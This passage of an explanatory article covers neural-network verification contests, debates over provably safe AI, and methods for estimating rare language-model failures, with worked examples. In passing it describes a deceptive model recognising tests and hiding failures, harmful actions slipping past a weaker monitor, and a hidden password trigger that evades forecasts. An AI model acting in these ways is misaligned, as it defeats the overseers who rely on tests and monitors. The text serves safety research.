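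α,β-CROWN, led by a team at the University of Illinois, won in both years. In 2026 it answered 3,164 questions in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 witnesses. Vibecheck answered 92%, PyRAT 79% and NeuralSAT 78%. SuperSimple managed 46%. It found 85% as many witnesses as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, though it didn't produce results on every set. Finding violations is evidently the easier half of the job.

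The share of questions solved varies a lot between sets:

| Set | Parameters | Inputs | Questions | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Wear of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 | 100% |
| Generated road scenes | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 95% |
| Image classifiers from the CORA team | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 84% |
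| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |

A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. The networks that generate road scenes are by far the largest here, but their five inputs vary only within small ranges. The CIFAR-100 classifiers are much smaller, but an attacker can change all 3,072 colour values at once.

These percentages don't estimate how often a verifier would succeed on a network that a company wants to use, because the people who propose a set also choose its difficulty. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100 set and removed the pictures that a basic version of its method could already verify. In another set, the proposer deliberately included pictures on which α,β-CROWN had failed after 1,000 seconds, and the best tool solved 63% of that set.

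### When two verifiers disagree

A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, but for most questions nobody knows the right answer beforehand. If one tool reports a proof and another a witness, the organisers run the network on the witness. If the witness violates the requirement, the proof was wrong. A false proof is therefore penalised only if another tool finds a witness.

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that counted as wrong, and even α,β-CROWN had one. Most of the 955 errors by a new tool called Agate came from a late bug that garbled its witnesses. SobolBox calculates no guaranteed bounds. It runs the network at many well-spread points, searches further from those that give the most extreme outputs, and reports that the requirement holds if no violation is possible within the range of outputs it has found. Its developer describes these answers as unsound.

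SobolBox got credit for 204 of them in the main track and was penalised only twice, both times on the generated road scenes. In that set it also got credit for nine requirements that it reported as true, while no sound verifier proved more than eight. Under these rules, a tool can raise its expected score by guessing "true" whenever the guess has more than a 15 in 16 chance of being right. The rules are reasonable for a contest but would be a poor standard for an aircraft. Two of the sets reduce the problem by using questions whose answers the proposers built in, including some with witnesses that are hard to find with gradient attacks.

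Rounding caused another kind of disagreement. In earlier years the organisers accepted witnesses that slightly broke the input limits, so a proof and a witness for the same question could both count as correct. Since 2026 the inputs must obey the limits exactly. If a witness violates the output requirement only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets the points, but the witness no longer overturns another tool's proof. In the longer term the organisers want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as they already do with witnesses.

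### The distance to language models

The largest network in the competition is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The largest version of Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024, has 405 billion, almost 3,000 times as many. Language models also use the transformer design, which is harder to bound than a stack of ReLU layers. The competition's two image-classifying transformers have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Their designers shrank them and replaced one standard component so that verifiers could handle them, and the questions allow each colour value to change by only 1/255. Larger transformers appear in two other sets, including the generated road scenes, but those networks have only four or five inputs.

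One set in the competition, safeNLP, deals with language. A language model turns a sentence such as "Are you a robot?" into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters uses them to decide whether the user is asking if the chatbot is human. The proposers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. A proof covers every point in the box, but it doesn't cover new wordings that land outside the box or show anything about the large model that produced the numbers.

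### Proven and attacked accuracy

An image classifier's proven accuracy is the share of test pictures that it labels correctly and that a verifier has proven no allowed change can cause it to mislabel. Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks trained in ways meant to make proofs easier. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture and was run on 10,000 pictures for each network. The last column below adds the undecided pictures to the proven ones. No attack using the allowed changes can reduce accuracy below the proven column, and the true robust accuracy can't exceed the last column if the verifier settled all the other pictures.

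| Pictures and limit | Network | Unaltered (%) | Proven (%) | Undecided (%) | Highest possible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 35.92 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 30.17 |
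| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 32.36 |

On an undecided picture, the network may have a weakness that the attack missed, or the label may be safe and the bounds too loose to prove it. In the first two rows, the wide network's proven accuracy is almost six points lower, but its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%. A buyer who compared only the proven figures might therefore pick the less robust network.

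At 8/255, the best proven accuracy in the table is 35.49%. The best network in the 2021 edition of the RobustBench ranking kept 66.56% accuracy under attack at the same limit, and later networks may do better. Loose bounds on the provable network can account for at most 1.34 points of this 31-point gap. The rest comes from differences between the two networks. Training for tight bounds lowers accuracy a lot, and the provable network gets only 57.19% of unaltered pictures right, compared with 92.23% for the RobustBench network. The RobustBench network may well have weaknesses that AutoAttack did not find, but nobody can tell how many without a proof.

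### What a proof leaves out

A verifier needs a requirement stated in numbers, which has been awkward even for simple networks. The competition's old file format could not express a requirement that compares two runs of a network, such as "a larger input must give a larger output". Some proposers worked around such limits by building parts of the requirement into the network itself. In 2026, all the sets in the main track adopted a new format that allows such comparisons. An international standard from 2023, ISO/IEC 24029-2, describes how to choose and apply formal methods when assessing a neural network's robustness. Neither the new format nor the standard helps a developer who wants to forbid bad medical advice, because nobody has a formula that defines it.

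Many of the input sets that verifiers can handle are also very small. In one set from indoor robotics, the camera may move by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by 0.00025 degrees. A proof for that range is valid, but the robot failures that people worry about involve much larger movements. The ACAS Xu requirements are better in this respect because some cover whole classes of encounters, but they concern only the advice at a single moment. Whether two aircraft collide also depends on how the drone turns, what the intruder does and what the network advises a second later.

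The program that runs on the machine can also behave differently from the network in the proof, as Szász and colleagues demonstrated. One of their networks had an accuracy of 98.11% or 0.11%, depending on numerical precision.

A verifier has to model the machine that runs the network, so modeling the ideal network more exactly would not solve this problem. On many machines, the order of additions varies from one run to the next, and Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that is sound when this happens. They suggest fixed-point arithmetic as a possible solution, because programmers can limit its rounding error in advance. That seems practical for a small network on a drone, whose makers control the hardware.

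### Could proofs make powerful AI safe?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending proofs far beyond networks like these to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. The approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification within the world model.

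They mainly argue that tests may be good enough against accidents, but an attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs, and a deceptive system may recognise a test and behave well until it is over. A proof holds even if the attacker searches harder than the testers did. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro make the related argument that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible, so they want hardware that won't run programs that lack a proof of safety.

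Critics accept the logic but object to the world model. Developers of driverless cars have strong reasons to want a proof that their cars won't crash, and they use formal methods on parts of the software, but no car comes with such a proof. Sensors are noisy, and the software's model of the road is only approximate. Other dangers would be far harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a machine for making DNA with a proven limit on the risk of harmful use. Proving that limit would require predicting what a new virus does to a human body, and in 2022 a leading simulation covered only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

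Another objection is that a proof about a machine's design doesn't show that the machine a buyer receives was built to that design. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't even tell which program is answering. The implementation gap that Szász and colleagues found is a small version of this problem, in a setting where everyone had the complete network.

Omohundro replies that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be proven, rather than try to verify whatever they happen to have built. He points out that every branch of engineering already has formal models and rules for safe design. The aim he describes, infrastructure that an AI system can't break into, is also narrower than the one his critics attack. An untrusted AI could propose a program or a chip with a proof, and a simple trusted checker would accept it only if the proof was valid.

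Proving that a program never leaks a key is much more plausible than proving that an agent never harms any other system. The first proof concerns the program's own behaviour, which its developers can describe completely, while the second would need a description of all the other systems, including their unknown faults. ACAS Xu belongs to the first kind. Researchers had a specification and eventually a verifier that could settle every question, and they needed no world model because the requirements concern only the network's own outputs. To prove that two aircraft stay apart, they would have to add a model of flight. That is possible, but an equivalent model for an assistant that talks to people would be much harder to build.

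The two sides also disagree about how much AI will help. Critics expect it to be of little use for building world models until systems are so capable that the proofs would come too late. The competition offers some evidence that AI can help with an easier task, writing verifiers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote most of Vibecheck under the direction of two researchers over two months. Vibecheck came second in 2026, with no answers counted as wrong. That is an impressive result, but writing a verifier doesn't require defining harm or modeling the people an AI system deals with.

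## Estimating failures too rare to sample

Today's verifiers can't handle a large language model, and a model that has no failures on 520 test prompts could still have a failure rate of up to 0.57%. A service that answers a billion queries a day could do a lot of harm even at a failure rate thousands of times lower. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, therefore wants to estimate the probability of failures that no tester has seen.

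### Why a search can't measure what it misses

An adversarial search that finds no failures doesn't estimate the failure rate, so it can't distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails once in a trillion inputs. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) points out that users may still stumble on inputs the red team never considered, and that a model that recognises a test may hide its failures.

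The Center proposes to treat the red team as a random process. A team that found nothing might still have had a small chance of success, and that chance is a definite number even if nobody ever observes a success. The quantity to estimate is

P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D

Here M is the model and M(x) is its response to the input x. C is the failure detector, which returns 1 if the response is a failure and 0 otherwise. D is the probability distribution over inputs.

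Both ingredients are hard to supply. The Center would build the detector from a weaker, trusted AI system that gets more time to think, can question the stronger system and can run its own experiments. If the stronger system can choose harmful actions that the detector can't recognise, the estimate will be close to zero even for a dangerous model. The detector may also raise false alarms, and if these are more common than the slips of a dangerous model that is trying to behave, the estimate can't distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

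The input distribution has to include the inputs that cause the failures. Adding enough noise to ordinary inputs will eventually cover every input, but it mostly produces nonsense that no user would type. A program that generates red-team prompts gives more realistic inputs. Neither method would help if the model failed only on an input the testers can't produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that somebody may solve after the model's release.

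The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how one could estimate the probability of a failure without observing one. Suppose the detector raises an alarm only if three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. The probability of an alarm is then 10⁻⁶ · 10⁻⁶ · 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million samples, while sampling alarms directly would take about 10¹⁸.

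The estimate is correct only if the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. The method therefore needs a good account of how the parts of a network depend on each other.

### A bell curve carried through the small network

The Center's simplest general method describes each layer by a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. A Gaussian for several numbers is defined by their means, variances and covariances, which measure how the numbers vary together. The method calculates these values after each step, then continues as if the numbers followed the Gaussian they define.

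The network with output y = |x1 − x2| can serve as a test because its true failure rates are known. Its inputs x1 and x2 are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, so each has mean 0 and variance 1/3.

1. The sums going into the two hidden units are z1 = x1 − x2 and z2 = x2 − x1. Each has mean 0 and variance 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, which is a standard deviation of σ = 0.816. The true distribution of z1 is a triangle, and the method replaces it with a Gaussian.
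2. For a Gaussian with mean 0, the output of a ReLU has mean σ/√(2π) = 0.326 and mean square σ²/2 = 0.333. The variance of each hidden unit is therefore 0.333 − 0.326² = 0.227.
3. One of the hidden units is always off, so the product h1 · h2 is always 0. The covariance is 0 − 0.326² = −0.106.
4. The output y = h1 + h2 has mean 0.326 + 0.326 = 0.65 and variance 0.227 + 0.227 − 2 · 0.106 = 0.242, which is a standard deviation of 0.49.

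The method's estimates of the mean (0.65) and standard deviation (0.49) are close to the true values of 0.67 and 0.47, so it describes typical outputs well. To estimate a failure rate, one calculates how many standard deviations the limit lies above the estimated mean. For a limit of 1.5, this is (1.5 − 0.65)/0.49 ≈ 1.72, and a Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by at least that much 4.2% of the time.

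| Event | Gaussian estimate | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| y above 1.5 | 4.2% | 6.25% |
| y above 1.9 | 0.56% | 0.25% |
| y above 2.1 | 0.16% | 0 |

The first estimate is a third too low, and the second is more than twice too high. The third gives a positive probability to an impossible event, since linear relaxation proved that y never exceeds 2. The same Gaussian also gives y a 9% chance of being negative. So an estimate of this kind is neither an upper nor a lower bound. A regulator who allowed a failure rate of 5% for requirement B would wrongly approve the network based on the 4.2% estimate.

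The relative error grows in the tail because the method matches only the mean and standard deviation, which depend mostly on typical outputs. Two distributions can share both and still produce extreme values at very different rates. Ignoring the covariances between hidden units, as if the units were independent, would raise the standard deviation to 0.67 and the first estimate to 10.4%.

The method is unnecessary on a network this small, because a thousand random points would usually estimate the 6.25% to within a percentage point. The calculation is worth using only when failures are too rare for sampling, which is also when its relative errors are largest.

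### What a layer-by-layer estimate forgets

The Alignment Research Center considers the layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed, even with better distributions than the Gaussian. Suppose the first layer of a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function h(x) whose output looks like a coin flip. The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two answers agree. They always agree, so the true probability of a 1 is 100%. But a layer-by-layer estimate doesn't track how the first answer was computed, so it treats the two answers as independent coin flips and gives 50%.

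One remedy would be to model all the layers together, but this creates a different problem. Suppose a function is equally likely to be 0 everywhere or 1 at exactly one of its N inputs, and finding out which is infeasible. A sensible estimate of the chance that a random input gives 1 is 1/(2N). But the true value is either 0 or 1/N, and an estimate taken from a logically consistent model of the network can be positive only if an input that gives 1 exists. The Center concludes that good estimates may have to come from summaries such as means and covariances, even if no possible distribution has exactly those values.

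Accurate estimates are infeasible in general, because the problem is at least NP-hard. The Center hopes for rougher estimates that can still distinguish a model that sometimes decides to cause harm from one that never does. Since harmful plans are complicated, it expects a model that decides to cause harm to carry them out far more often than the other would by accident. That seems plausible for elaborate plans, but less so for simple harms, such as an agent deleting the wrong files.

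### Rare words from small transformers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several estimation methods on a task with known answers. They used three small transformers with one, two and four layers, each with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens (words or pieces of words). They counted it as a failure when a model chose one particular token as the next one. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as random hexadecimal strings, English words or fragments of Python code, and each token was independent of the others.

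To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, from each distribution. They then picked 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The estimation methods had a budget of only 2¹⁶ runs, or 65,536. With that budget, plain sampling should see even the commonest of these tokens less than once on average. (The "true" values have errors of their own. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ should turn up about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the count could easily be off by half.)

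Two of the methods used importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the failure more common, and weights each failure by p(x)/q(x), where p is the input's original probability and q is its probability under the new distribution. On the small network, the chance that y exceeds 1.9 is 0.25%, so 100 random points will probably miss it. If the tester instead draws points only from two squares with sides of 0.1, at the corners (1, −1) and (−1, 1), half of them have y above 1.9. The two squares make up 0.5% of the input square, so the estimate is 0.5 · 0.5% = 0.25%, which matches the true probability.

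If the tester knows about only one of the corners, her estimate will be 0.125%, and nothing in her results will show that it misses half of the failures. Importance sampling thus makes it possible to estimate a failure rate from a search, but the search still has to find the failures first.

Wu and Hilton's first version of importance sampling favors tokens that raise the target token's score on average, treating each position in the text separately. The second version takes a random walk through possible texts, replacing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together. It adapts an algorithm that others developed to find jailbreaks.

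The other two methods work even when no sampled input produces the target token. The simpler one fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, much like the calculation on the small network. The other, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), records the numbers in the model's last layer for each sampled input and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target.

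QLD assumes that uncorrelated parts are independent, which need not be true. In the small network's inputs, for example, the difference x1 − x2 and the sum x1 + x2 are uncorrelated. But combining a difference of 1.9 from one point with a sum of 1.5 from another gives x1 = 1.7, which is outside the allowed range.

Both importance-sampling methods beat QLD, and QLD beat the Gaussian, which was barely better than guessing the same value for every token. Of the two importance-sampling methods, the one that treats positions separately beat the random walk on smaller models but lost to it on larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

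The lead of importance sampling may have been understated. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, more advanced sampling methods might have done better still, but the team did not build them. It was more interested in the alternative because importance sampling can work only if somebody can find a failing input. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

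The task was also much easier than the one the Center cares about. A developer worried about a single token could block it with a filter, but harmful behaviour usually takes a long series of tokens or actions.

### Has calculation overtaken sampling?

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center adopted the more specific goal of estimating a network's average output at least as well as random sampling does in the same computing time. A failure rate is also an average, of an output that is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The Center conjectures that this goal can always be met, and that every network has an explanation of its structure, not much longer than the network itself, from which an algorithm can deduce good estimates. The conjecture requires the algorithm to answer a range of randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't simply state the answer.

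Such an algorithm is not supposed to generalise from examples. Suppose it has a crude argument that a network's average output is 0, then checks 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 each time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, but this algorithm should return 100/2ⁿ, because it has no reason yet to expect the same output elsewhere. Without a good explanation it would do far worse than sampling, so a useful version of the conjecture needs a way to find the explanation with a reasonable amount of computation. The Center hopes to build up the explanation during training, in about the time training takes.

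The first clear success came in May 2026. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied plain layered networks whose weights are random, as they are before training. (Gabriel Wu, who worked with Hilton in 2024, is a different researcher.) Their method extends the Gaussian calculation by also tracking higher cumulants, numbers that describe how a distribution departs from a bell curve. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions in some cases matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation.

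The new method's advantage over random sampling was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues used it to estimate the chance that a unit exceeds a high threshold, with about as much computation as 5,695 random samples would take. With that many samples, random sampling is less accurate than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. The new method had a typical error below 30% for probabilities 100 times lower, around 1 in 570,000.

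This result depends on the network being wide. In a wide random network, any two units are only weakly related, so a simple approximation of their covariance is good enough. In the two-unit network, by contrast, each unit's input is exactly the negative of the other's. Using the approximation from the paper's version for means and covariances changes the covariance in the third step above from −0.106 to −0.167 and lowers the estimated chance of exceeding 1.5 from 4.2% to 0.7%. The true value is 6.25%. Depth is also a problem, as the most detailed version did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers.

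The method also doesn't carry over to trained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular departures from the bell curve important, and that the algorithm would need a way to choose which ones to track. Even on random networks, the method often takes more wall-clock time than sampling, because nobody has optimised the code for real hardware. The center has since started a public contest with the platform AIcrowd to improve its algorithms, still for random networks.

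For trained language models, the best evidence comes from Parulekar and Liu (2026) at Johns Hopkins University. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* uses the 2024 benchmark and the same three transformers to test a new method, GA-AMLS, which reaches a rare event in stages. On the small network, one could estimate the chance that y exceeds 1 (25%), then the chance that it exceeds 1.5 given that it exceeds 1 (25%), then 1.75 (25%), then 1.9 (16%). The product is 0.25%, but no stage requires estimating a probability below 16%. GA-AMLS does this with the numbers in the model's last layer, after fitting a distribution to them that allows more extreme values than a Gaussian.

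The new comparison changes the 2024 ranking. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, GA-AMLS beat every older method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. Importance sampling often found no failing input for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero.

Much of the change probably comes from the scoring. Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the loss r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, only 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. To avoid infinite losses, they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody has the true probabilities outside an experiment, so they score the unadjusted estimates, which is the fairer test of what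 a method could do in practice.

The choice between the two activation-based methods depends on how much each kind of error matters. QLD usually estimates too high, so it beats GA-AMLS when the score penalizes underestimates heavily. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model may prefer that bias, although a method that always raised false alarms would soon stop being useful. GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average, but its errors vary more from token to token, and it sometimes gives estimates that are far too low because the fitted distribution has the wrong tail. Its advantage also comes mostly from the rarest tokens, where the reference values are least certain.

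Calculation without any samples now outperforms sampling on wide random networks. On small trained transformers, activation-based methods now outperform importance sampling under a more realistic score, though they still run the model on thousands of inputs to learn what its activations look like.

### Forecasting from the worst results in a test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, estimate the risk of rare failures without a model of the activations or a list of failures. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the harmful behaviour. An ordinary pass-or-fail test can't distinguish two queries that both get a refusal, even if one has a 1 in 100 chance of a harmful answer and the other 1 in a billion.

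The method ranks the test queries by elicitation probability p and converts the ten highest values into scores, −ln(−ln p). It then fits a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line gives an estimate of the highest elicitation probability to expect among a much larger number of queries.

Suppose, for illustration, that the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when the number of queries grows tenfold. If that pattern continues, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of 10⁻², or 1%, and the worst in 100,000 will have 10⁻¹, or 10%. The forecast depends heavily on a few test results. If the worst query in 1,000 had a probability of 10⁻⁵ instead, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about 1%.

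A harmful answer can become likely over many queries even if each query is very unlikely to produce one. If each of 100,000 queries independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast both this total risk and the risk from the worst single query.

The main experiments concerned instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each. For speed, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. Forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000. Overall, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores of all queries.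 Like the Gaussian on the small network, this bell curve takes its shape from typical cases and extends it to extreme ones, which makes it unreliable there.

The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method's forecasts are therefore useful as warnings, but a low forecast is weak grounds for releasing a model.

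In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for keywords. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. Sampling each query hundreds of times takes a lot of compute, which importance sampling could reduce. Parulekar and Liu describe 2026 work in which researchers altered a model's activations to make it unsafe, sampled harmful answers from the altered model, and reweighted them to estimate how often the original model would give such answers.

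The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Attackers who learn from the model's refusals would break this assumption, as would customers who use the model for something new. The method also assumes that the test is large enough to show the pattern in the extreme values. The longest forecasts went three orders of magnitude beyond the test, so nobody has checked the extrapolation at the scale of billions of queries.

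A hidden trigger would also defeat the forecast. If a model misbehaves only when a query contains a certain password, queries without the password needn't have raised elicitation probabilities, and the ten worst would not show what the password does. Jones and colleagues suggest applying the method to real queries after release, when a rising maximum probability could serve as an alarm. That would help with behaviour that becomes gradually more likely as queries get worse, but it would give no warning before a password first triggered a failure.
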